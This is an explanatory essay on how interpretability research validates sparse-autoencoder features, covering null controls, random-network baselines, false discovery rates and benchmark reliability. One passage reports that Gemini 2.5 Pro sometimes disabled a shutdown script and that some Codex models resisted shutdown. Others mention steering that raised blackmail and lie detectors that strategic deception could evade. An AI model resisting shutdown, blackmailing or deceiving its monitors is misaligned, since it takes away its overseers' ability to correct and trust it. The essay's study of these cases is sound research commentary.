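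The figure falls to 47.0% if "the circuit" and some conventional verbs are treated as harmless habits of wording. Hedges did not lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Language models annotated the claims, and people checked some of the annotations. About 80% of the 43 claims checked against the original papers needed no correction. Seven language models agreed only moderately on which rung a claim's wording belonged to. Joshi and colleagues say the result concerns how readers might interpret the papers, and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

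Papers on circuits had the highest average rate of such gaps, at 64%, while applied papers had the lowest, at 35%. Joshi and colleagues single out Kramár and colleagues' paper on Gemini's probes for its careful language, because it reports how well the probes perform and makes no claims about mechanisms. This favours the pragmatist, since researchers who set out to claim only usefulness seem less likely to overstate their evidence.

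### Identifiability and the objection to proxy tasks

Even evidence from the right rung may not settle the answer. An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions determine its value. Often they only narrow the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. For an engineer who has only staff messages, "medicine" and "formal register" may belong to the same equivalence class until the chatty post distinguishes them.

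Joshi and colleagues use this idea against a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who want researchers to choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards some ultimate goal, and to judge their methods by the results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. Their example is the sparse probes that failed on altered texts in experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues. In their view, the training data had not determined which features should carry over, and identifiability theory could have predicted the failure.

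In terms of the odds formula, they are asking for a low false-success rate. Anyone who infers a mechanism from a proxy should clearly meet this demand, but it is less clear that someone who only wants the filter to work has to.

### The pragmatist's best answer

A pragmatist can point out that rival explanations cause trouble only where the proxy and the goal differ. If the engineers test the filter on 1,000 messages drawn at random from the traffic it will handle, and it sorts 97% correctly, they can expect its accuracy in use to be within about one percentage point of that. This follows from sampling statistics, whether the latent responds to medicine, register or something else. They need to worry about rival explanations only when the traffic changes.

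Even then, a method can carry over to new data without proof that it has identified the model's variables. Logistic regression, which has no such proof, often did better on the altered texts that defeated many sparse probes, which also lack one. Smith and colleagues' linear probe for harmful intent also carried over to unfamiliar prompts. Joshi and colleagues could fairly reply that this test did rule out a rival explanation, that the probe was only detecting alarming words, since Smith and colleagues had included harmless requests containing such words. Both sides want tests that would expose a method that works for the wrong reason, and they differ mainly on whether anyone also needs a theory of what the tests have identified.

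Joshi and colleagues themselves provide the pragmatist's best argument, because they hold that different tasks need different strengths of identification. They suggest these minimum requirements:

| Task | What the method has to recover | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classification | The variables up to any reversible linear mixing and shifting | Sorting clinical messages |
| Steering | Each concept's group of dimensions, though they may be mixed within the group | Making answers more medical without making them more formal |
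| Editing knowledge | Each variable separately, up to order and scale | Correcting one drug's maximum dose |

The first row is easy to verify. Suppose the true variables are h and a method recovers h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix that mixes them and c shifts them. A probe that computes w·h + b gives exactly the same output as one that computes w′·h′ + b′, with w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·c, so the two make the same decision on every message. A classifier therefore works equally well even if the method blends medicine and register in every coordinate, provided the probe can use all the coordinates. But steering along one of those coordinates will change both medicine and register.

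Joshi and colleagues present the requirements as a starting point, and leave open how weak a form of identification is enough in practice. Stronger guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. They describe a type of SAE that provably recovers the concepts that vary between pairs of texts, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. Researchers have to check on real data that this doesn't happen, much as they would have to check a proxy. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the model might not compute with a feature even if it is uniquely recovered.

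The pragmatist's answer works well for the hospital's filter, because the engineers can sample its goal directly. It works less well when researchers use a proxy for something they cannot sample, such as how a model will behave once it has powers it now lacks. Random sampling cannot help then, and researchers need some reason to think that whatever produced success on the proxy will still be present in the case they care about. An account of the mechanism could provide that reason, as could success on many varied proxies, if few rival explanations would account for all of it.

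### Usefulness among other virtues

Scientists don't judge explanations only by what they can do with them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two studies of the same algorithmic task that proposed mechanisms that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

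Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness, which is the probability that an explanation gives to data no one had when it was proposed. They contrast fruitfulness with accuracy on the data already at hand, and compare the two to a model's scores on test and training data. By this standard, the filter's success counts as fruitfulness only if the engineers measured it on messages they had not used to choose the latent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank fruitfulness among the three most important virtues of an explanation, along with simplicity and being hard to vary.

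An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the score

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. Suppose someone amends the label to "medicine, except for plant names". If the exception makes the observed activity eight times as probable, it gains 3 bits. If it takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by 7 and the exception isn't worth having. With only the staff messages to explain, however, replacing "medicine" with "formal register" leaves the score about where it was. The label is easy to vary, however useful the filter is.

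Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation ties separate observations together. For two observations it is

log [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E))]

Let x₁ be the observation that the latent is active on the chatty post, and x₂ the observation that ablating it there makes the advice worse. If an explanation E gives each a probability of 0.5 but gives both together 0.45, the joint probability is 1.8 times the 0.25 expected if they were independent, so the logarithm of the ratio is positive. The mechanism claim links the two observations in this way because ablation can do harm only if the latent was active. Success on a single task can't show that an explanation has this virtue, since there is only one kind of result to explain.

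Simplicity can mislead as a guide to truth, because there are several ways to measure it. The sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent even when the model represents colour and shape separately, so the simplest description by that measure can be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to measure how many bits a description takes, but they regard the choice of measure as an open question. Van Fraassen went further and held that simplicity is a reason to use a theory but no reason to believe it.

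Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate SAEs well for making testable claims and poorly for unifying different results or appealing to general laws. They also warn that some latents help reconstruct the activations but hardly affect what the model does. In another paper, they distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps match the model's own. Most useful tasks test the outputs, so success on them may not show which kind of explanation one has.

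The method they rate most highly, compact proofs, is itself a use for an explanation. A researcher uses a proposed mechanism to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof of a bound close to the true accuracy. A wrong explanation will usually lead to a long proof or a bound too low to be useful, so this task should have a much lower false-success rate than sorting messages. No one yet knows how to make the method work for large language models.

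## How often meaningless features pass the tests

Researchers can measure the false-success rate in the odds formula by running a test on null features, such as random directions, and counting how many pass.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar results from interpretability, where probes, SAEs and even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They also ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomised copy of the language model BERT. A simple probe on its activations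 still predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative.

A random network differs from the salmon in that its activations still depend on the text, whereas nothing about the photographs reached the salmon's brain. A probe can learn to recognise words such as "awful" from these activations, and may then be a good detector. But it would be a mistake to conclude that training had taught the network about sentiment. Whether a null feature's success counts as a false acceptance therefore depends on what someone claims about the feature.

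### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. A third was the model before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by new random noise every time the token appeared.

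They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model label them. To score a label, they marked tokens in a passage and asked the language model whether these were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, so no one could tell from the scores alone whether the model had learned anything. The control scored close to chance. The SAEs' reconstruction accuracy showed a broadly similar pattern.

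One measure did separate them. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activity on its strongest passages. A latent that is active only on the word "dose" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it tended to be lower and did not rise, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to label well. High entropy is no proof of an abstract concept, though, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

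The gap in label scores between trained and randomised versions of a model also varied by setting. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in smaller models, and earlier work had found a clear gap in models with a single layer. SAEs on models trained to play chess also did considerably better than SAEs on random models.

A defender of SAEs can reply that an SAE that finds sparse structure in a random network is describing the activations correctly. Any given word or topic is absent from most texts, and a random network may largely preserve this sparsity, or even add to it. Heap and colleagues use toy models to show that this is plausible, but they don't settle the explanation. On this account the latents are not meaningless, but a good label is still poor evidence that the model learned to compute the feature.

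### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained everything else. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The scores below are for one design of SAE, at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

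| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures how accurate the reconstruction is, with 1 being perfect. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tasks. In the editing task, researchers replace the values of some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The goal is to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

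Automatic labels for the soft-frozen latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. The frozen encoder did much worse. Labels for only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, and guessing would score 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline in the table comes close to the fully trained SAE on all three. They also ran 30 significance tests per measure across several layers, models and SAE designs. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 tests for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Some of the ties in editing are uninformative, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. Every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 at the later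 Gemma layer and in Llama 3 8B.

The soft-frozen latents are also less random than they sound. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, training can reach

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has a cosine of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so d could be about 30 times as well aligned with a real feature as a random direction would be. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, but even this limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with u. The encoder was free to learn in both cases.

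The results still show that learning the directions raises scores on these benchmarks surprisingly little. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's size raises probing scores, since some of its 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

They also consider the objection that SAEs may learn features through groups of latents. When each probe could use five latents, the fully trained SAEs led the best baseline by 3.0% to 7.9%. They consider this lead small and point out that people label and steer latents one at a time. That is a fair reply to someone who labels a single latent "medicine", but the lead appeared in every setting they report, which suggests that training found some additional structure.

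In their other experiment, they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, so they could check which directions an SAE recovered. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Real features do not occur independently as these did, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The experiment still shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with an almost entirely wrong dictionary.

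### Rejecting null features and confirming real ones

A test that rejects every null feature may still accept many latents whose labels are wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) therefore distinguishes three rates. The null acceptance rate is the share of null candidates that pass a test, and the positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine ones. The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates that also pass a separate test of something the claim about them implies.

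The paper's simplest example comes from physics, where researchers often want a simplified description of a system whose current values are enough to predict that description's future values, without the original details. A description that assigns zero to every state meets this requirement perfectly. It passed the researchers' test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them.

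For SAEs, the researchers tested enrichment, which measures how much likelier a particular next token is when the latent is active:

enrichment = P(token | latent active) / P(token)

A latent passed if its most enriched token had an enrichment above 4. The researchers trained four SAEs, on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and tested four null features in each. These were a random direction, a strongly enriched latent's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same latent's direction with added noise, and a latent that was almost never active. All 16 failed, with enrichments of 1.2 or less.

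This null acceptance rate of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If 17% of such features passed in general, 16 independent ones would still all fail about 5% of the time. Some may also have failed only because they were active too often. By Bayes' theorem, enrichment equals P(active | token) / P(active), so a feature that is active on more than a quarter of tokens cannot reach 4, regardless of its meaning. The researchers counted the first three kinds as active wherever the activation contained any positive amount of the direction, which could easily be often. They acknowledge that this set of null features "tests little".

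The researchers then took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE and subtracted each latent's contribution from the activations. A latent passed if this raised the model's prediction loss on the latent's own token, and raised it more there than elsewhere by at least 1.96 standard errors. They excluded 191 latents whose tokens were too rare in the test texts and 4 that had no suitable controls, which left 405. They compared each of these with three control latents from the same layer that were about as active but associated with other tokens. The test was passed by 45% of the selected latents and 0.5% of the controls.

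That large difference is good evidence that enrichment predicts what a latent does. But the 0.005 rate depends on a majority rule for the three controls. With only one control per latent, the rate was 0.02, close to the 0.025 expected by chance at a threshold of 1.96. The controls are also real latents paired with the wrong token, so the rate applies to labels that have little to do with the latent. A more plausible wrong label, such as "medicine" on a latent for formal register, could pass far more often.

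The other 55% of selected latents may still be correctly labelled. The researchers checked whether the ablation test could detect real effects by trying it on directions calculated from the model's gradients to influence each token. It detected 90% of these in the two Pythia-160M SAEs but only 7% in one of the Pythia-410M SAEs. In the two SAEs where the test passed this check, ablation supported 40% of the selected latents and none of the controls. A different intervention, activating each latent where it is normally silent, supported 65% of the 405 latents, but this test had no matched controls. Counting latents with rare tokens as failures would lower the main result from 45% to 31%.

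The researchers fixed a plan before their first run, which gave rates of 0.46 for selected latents and 0.07 for controls. They then changed several parts of the procedure, including the definition of a latent's token and the form of ablation, and ran it again. The selected latents did much better than the controls in both runs, but the control rate depended heavily on the procedure. No one has repeated the experiment on a large model, where labels are often more abstract than a single next token.

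### Choosing among many latents

Even a false-acceptance rate of 0.005 is high for someone searching a large dictionary. Suppose 1,000 latents have nothing to do with medicine, and each independently has a 0.005 chance of passing a test for it. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

and on average five will pass. If the dictionary also contains 20 genuine medicine latents that each have a 0.8 chance of passing, 16 of those will pass on average, and about a quarter of the accepted latents will be false. If it contains only one genuine latent, most of the accepted ones will be false.

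A researcher could make the test strict enough to keep the chance of even one false acceptance below 5%. Each meaningless latent could then have only about a 0.00005 chance of passing, so the test would also reject many genuine latents. Statisticians often tolerate some mistakes instead and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of acceptances that are false.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this to find latents associated with positive or negative film reviews. The paper uses model-X knockoffs, a method statisticians had already developed for problems with many variables. Every latent X gets an artificial counterpart, its knockoff X̃. Swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged, so the knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the originals.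 The researcher generates the knockoffs without looking at the reviews' labels, so they can't add any information about sentiment.

Enkhbayar then fits a single logistic regression to the latents and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. The statistic for latent j compares the sizes of its weight β and its knockoff's weight β̃:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A latent that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones have W at or above t. The method accepts every latent with W at or above the smallest t for which

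(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will tolerate. With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar accepted 129 of 512 latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M. At most 11 latents can have lost to their knockoffs by the threshold amount, since a twelfth would have made the ratio 13/129, just above 0.1.

The guarantee covers the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 latents could be false, contrary to what Enkhbayar suggests. Some of the other 383 may also be related to sentiment. The method can miss latents whose effects are too weak to detect, and it can miss latents that duplicate information in others, because it tests what each latent adds to the rest. The guarantee also requires knockoffs with the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a Gaussian distribution, but an SAE's latents are never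 negative and are often exactly zero. The 512 candidates were the most active of 32,768 latents, which excludes most rare ones, and the results come from one layer and one random seed.

Knockoffs protect only against chance associations with the labels. If clinical questions from the hospital's staff are more formal than their other messages, a latent for formal language could correctly pass a knockoff test for clinical questions. A latent for the word "awful" in a randomised network could pass the sentiment test in the same way. Enkhbayar acknowledges that an association with the labels need not be causal.

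Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why controlling chance errors can't fill this gap. Two networks could give the same outputs for every activation that natural texts produce, yet respond differently when the activations are changed in a direction in which those texts never vary them. No score calculated only from the recorded activations and outputs could distinguish the two networks. In tests on four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions based on probes gave the right sign for the effect of ablating a latent in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions based on gradients. A probe can score below 50% because it may predict no change at all, for example when it reads only the last token and the latent is active earlier.

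### Uses with and without null tests

Researchers have mostly run null tests on the uses that are easiest to score. They have tested random networks, random labels and partly random SAEs on predicting when a latent will be active and on detecting properties of texts, and these have often done well. They have fewer results for editing and ablation. Anthropic's steering test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 included ten random latents, and the study of persona directions used random groups of directions. AxBench compared steering methods with one another, so we can't tell from it how much of an SAE latent's low score a meaningless direction could have matched.

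Researchers have done less of this kind of testing for debugging and discovery. The auditing benchmarks and the headline study mainly compared SAEs with other tools. An auditor might benefit from any list of plausible labels because it suggests more varied questions. Researchers could check this by giving some auditors the real latents with their labels shuffled. If those auditors found as many hidden behaviours as auditors with the correct labels, the labels would have been useful for prompting ideas but not very informative about the model.

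Méloux and colleagues, who describe their approach as pragmatist and cite Dewey and Chang, want researchers to routinely compare their findings with those from a randomised copy of the same network. They call this "a very low bar" and would prefer comparisons with rival accounts of what the network computes. The hospital's engineers could start by repeating their entire search on a randomised copy of the model and testing the best latent on new messages. If that latent also sorted 97% of messages correctly, their original filter would be just as useful, but its success would be no reason to think that training had taught the model to represent medicine.

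## Choosing the tasks, and what convenient benchmarks do to the verdict

Comparing a latent with null features shows how easy a test is to pass, but not whether the test was worth running. Researchers use tasks to decide which features and methods to keep, and they often choose the tasks that are easiest to score. In 2025 a leading interpretability team concluded that it had judged its work on SAEs by the wrong measures, and it proposed a rule for choosing better ones.

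### A goal, a proxy task and simple methods first

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they no longer aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They want a project to start from a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. Such a goal usually concerns future models, so they can rarely study it directly and instead choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop a more complicated one only if these fail.

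A proxy task is good enough, on their account, if success on it would make a researcher believe that the goal is closer. In one of their examples, the goal is to control what a model learns from fine-tuning when the data contains a misleading cue that no one can remove. The proxy task is to fine-tune a model on data in which every example contains the cue, and to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several methods failed, the researchers succeeded by ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning.

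Sometimes a simple method is enough to explain a model's behaviour. The team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model complied every time, and they never needed to look at its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not extend beyond Gemini.

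Nanda and colleagues regret how they worked on SAEs in 2024, when they judged new designs by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but no one knew what a smaller but nonzero error would allow people to do. The researchers learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they had predicted that sparse probes would generalize better to unfamiliar texts, and this mostly turned out to be false. They now think SAEs are good for finding things no one was looking for, and that someone who already knows what to study does better by building a dataset. They doubt they could have reached this view with any confidence by tracking reconstruction and sparsity.

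Nanda and colleagues propose a rule for choosing research, whereas Peirce, James and Chang each tried to say what makes a claim true. A realist could follow the rule as easily as an instrumentalist could.

Under the rule, researchers who explore without a task in mind should finish by testing their idea in terms that don't depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, they might find that a latent affects the output and seems to represent recognising tests. Nanda and colleagues would be more impressed to hear that steering with a vector made from prompts about tests makes the model blackmail people more often. The blackmail result is better evidence that the researchers have found something that matters, because it doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation of a latent. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that vector.

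### Curiosity, the "trap" and ambitious interpretability

In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that planning for impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years, which is roughly the horizon the post recommends.

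Nanda and colleagues anticipated this objection and think it might be right. They want part of the field to do curiosity-driven research, but they expect too many people to choose it because it is the most enjoyable. They suggest exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task to confirm the findings. In one project, researchers using SAEs to study false answers came across latents that were active on the names of people and things the model had learned facts about. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question.

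Ngo's examples are a stronger argument against requiring a goal than against requiring a test. Newton could not have listed the uses of mechanics, but he could check his theory against the motion of the moon. So someone can agree with Ngo about curiosity and still accept the advice to end with an objective check.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh makes a different criticism. He describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for whether they have improved a chosen metric. He worries that only the second will count, because it is easier to read. Researchers who work with activations have extra overhead, and then have to compete with methods that ignore activations. The research that survives will be whatever beats the baseline, even if other research taught people more.

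yogesh's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, a 2026 method in which a language model describes another model's activations in words. Anthropic warned that the description might include things the activation does not contain, and that no one can tell which part of the activation led to the description. yogesh concludes that the method fails for understanding models and may also fail for monitoring them.

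This example doesn't support his argument well. A method can produce false claims and still be useful, as long as people check its output. The activation oracle in AuditBench, which works on a similar principle, was a good guide to one hidden behaviour. But his general worry is reasonable. An SAE's loss to prompting on AxBench is almost no evidence about whether a model uses a latent, yet results like this have led people to give SAEs lower priority.

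Nanda and colleagues have a partial answer, because their proxy tasks can test understanding. For example, a researcher might predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving someone, then try that change. They also consider baselines crucial for a project that offers a new method, but less so for one that offers an insight. On their view, a good explanation of a model's behaviour does not have to beat prompting at any task. Reviewers and employers may not respect this distinction.

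Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal that Google DeepMind's team gave up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several of the programmer's wrong assumptions at once. He also expects understanding to last longer, since people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of what would break it.

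Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, and thinks ambitious research can have it. One of his measures tests explanations of when a feature is active. Researchers use the explanation to predict the feature's activity, put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones, and see how much worse the model performs. With the label "medicine", they would predict activity on the chatty post about the sick child and none on the formal letter of condolence. If the latent responds to formal register instead, both predictions are wrong, and the model should perform worse wherever its later layers rely on the latent. This measure covers all kinds of text, so a wrong label is less likely to pass than on a single task. However, it would miss a wrong label on a latent that the model ignores, because changing that latent doesn't make the model perform worse.

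Every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures of this kind, so Gao wants researchers to start with weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. He reports that his team can now explain some behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. A 2022 explanation of a behaviour of roughly similar complexity needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. But he acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be easier to interpret.

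One commenter replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter also didn't see why anyone should call it ambitious to aim only for more reliable answers to particular questions. Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious research to stop. They consider it one bet among several and want people to judge it by its results on tasks.

The two sides therefore disagree more about what to measure than about whether to measure progress. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect the pragmatic approach to have effects sooner and to work better on large models. They rate the ambitious approach as harder for a deceptive model to fool, and don't consider either one best for every purpose. These ratings are based on their judgement rather than on measurements. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*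 (2025) also finds strengths and gaps in both positions, and credits the pragmatic one with tying research to actual behaviour and data.

### Goodhart's law and construct validity

Any measure that researchers pursue is subject to Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do extremely well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives people strategically.

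Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and the model admits to 90 of them in writing. Detector A catches every lie with an admission and no others, so it scores 90. Detector B catches 80% of lies, with or without an admission, so it scores 80. A team that wants the highest score will choose A, but against a model that never writes admissions, A catches nothing while B still catches 80%. The benchmark may have been a fair guide as long as no one was building detectors to score well on it, because few people would have built A for any other reason.

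Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy when it stops tracking the goal. This is sensible, but researchers can follow it only if they have another way to tell whether they are getting closer to the goal. To discover that detector A is useless, they need examples of strategic deception, which are hard to find. The team admits that it might be reasonable not to study lie detection until better examples exist.

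A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing before anyone tries to beat it. Psychologists would say that such a benchmark lacks construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed in a well-known 1955 paper. A test has construct validity if its score measures the quality the test is named for. This differs from reliability, which means that repeating the test gives the same result. Regnault's comparison of similar thermometers tested reliability.

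The hidden-objective auditing game is a good example from interpretability. Its name suggests it measures how well people can find a model's secret goal. Nanda and colleagues admire the study, but point out that some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for suspicious training documents. If a model developed a goal during ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find.

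### How SAEBench compares dictionaries

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs with one another. Developers often justify a new design by a small gain on these tests, and others then build on whichever design won. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of them:

| Test | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | how well a few latents classify texts from 5 datasets |
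| sae-probes | the same for the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, with more careful fitting |
| Automated labelling | how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from its label |
| RAVEL | whether changing some latents alters one fact about something, such as a city's country, and leaves other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether removing some latents cures a probe of relying on a misleading cue |
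| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether removing some latents damages one probe and spares related ones |

SCR is an automatic version of SHIFT, the method for repairing a classifier that relied on gender. The researcher trains a probe to recognise a profession from texts in which, for example, all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman. The probe can succeed by detecting gender. The researcher then finds the N latents whose average activity differs most between texts about men and texts about women, ablates them, and tests the probe on texts in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

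SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a fair probe − accuracy before)

where the fair probe learned from texts without the misleading pattern. If ablation raises the accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74, and a fair probe reaches 0.95, the score is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4.

For TPP, the researcher trains one probe for each of four professions. They find the N latents whose removal does most damage to the probe for doctors, ablate them, and compute

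TPP = drop in accuracy for doctors − average drop for the other three professions

They then repeat this for each profession and average the results. If the probe for doctors loses 0.30 and the others lose 0.05 on average, that profession contributes 0.25. A high score is supposed to mean that the SAE keeps the professions in separate latents. Both tests usually use N = 10, but SAEBench reports results for values from 2 to 500.

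### A gap of 0.05 on SCR

Suppose a developer scores two SAEs once each on SCR with N = 500, and the new design gets 0.38 while the old one gets 0.33. To find out how large such a gap must be to exceed noise, Chanin ran each test five times on a single SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the five scores had to be noise. For SCR at N = 500, the standard deviation s of those scores was 0.022.

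The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s comes from only five runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 for 95% confidence rises to 2.776, and the smallest gap that counts is

2.776 × √2 × 0.022 ≈ 0.086

The developer's gap of 0.05 is well below this, so it is no reason to prefer the new design. On sae-probes with five latents, s was only 0.002, so a gap of 0.008 would be enough.

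The developer could run the test five times on each SAE and compare the averages. If the scores varied as much as before, the threshold would fall to 2.306 × 0.022 × √(2/5), or about 0.032, and a gap of 0.05 would exceed it. But the noise also depends on the SAE, so developers should measure it on their own. The standard deviation for the same test was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2, which would put the single-run thresholds at about 0.03 and 0.24.

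### Scores that fall as an SAE learns

Repeating a test that measures the wrong thing can remove only the noise in its scores. Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs and scored each one at 28 points during training. At N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. Even at N = 10, SCR fell for two of the four.

This is suspicious but not conclusive, because an SAE could get better at describing activations and worse at separating gender from profession as training continues. Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, so he trained 35 of them, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. He measured each SAE's quality by matching every latent to a true direction and averaging the cosines. The table gives the correlation between this average and each score. A correlation of 1 means the two rank the SAEs identically,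 and −1 means they rank them in reverse order.

| Test | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, on common directions that the SAEs had room to learn | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, on rarer directions that they did not | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

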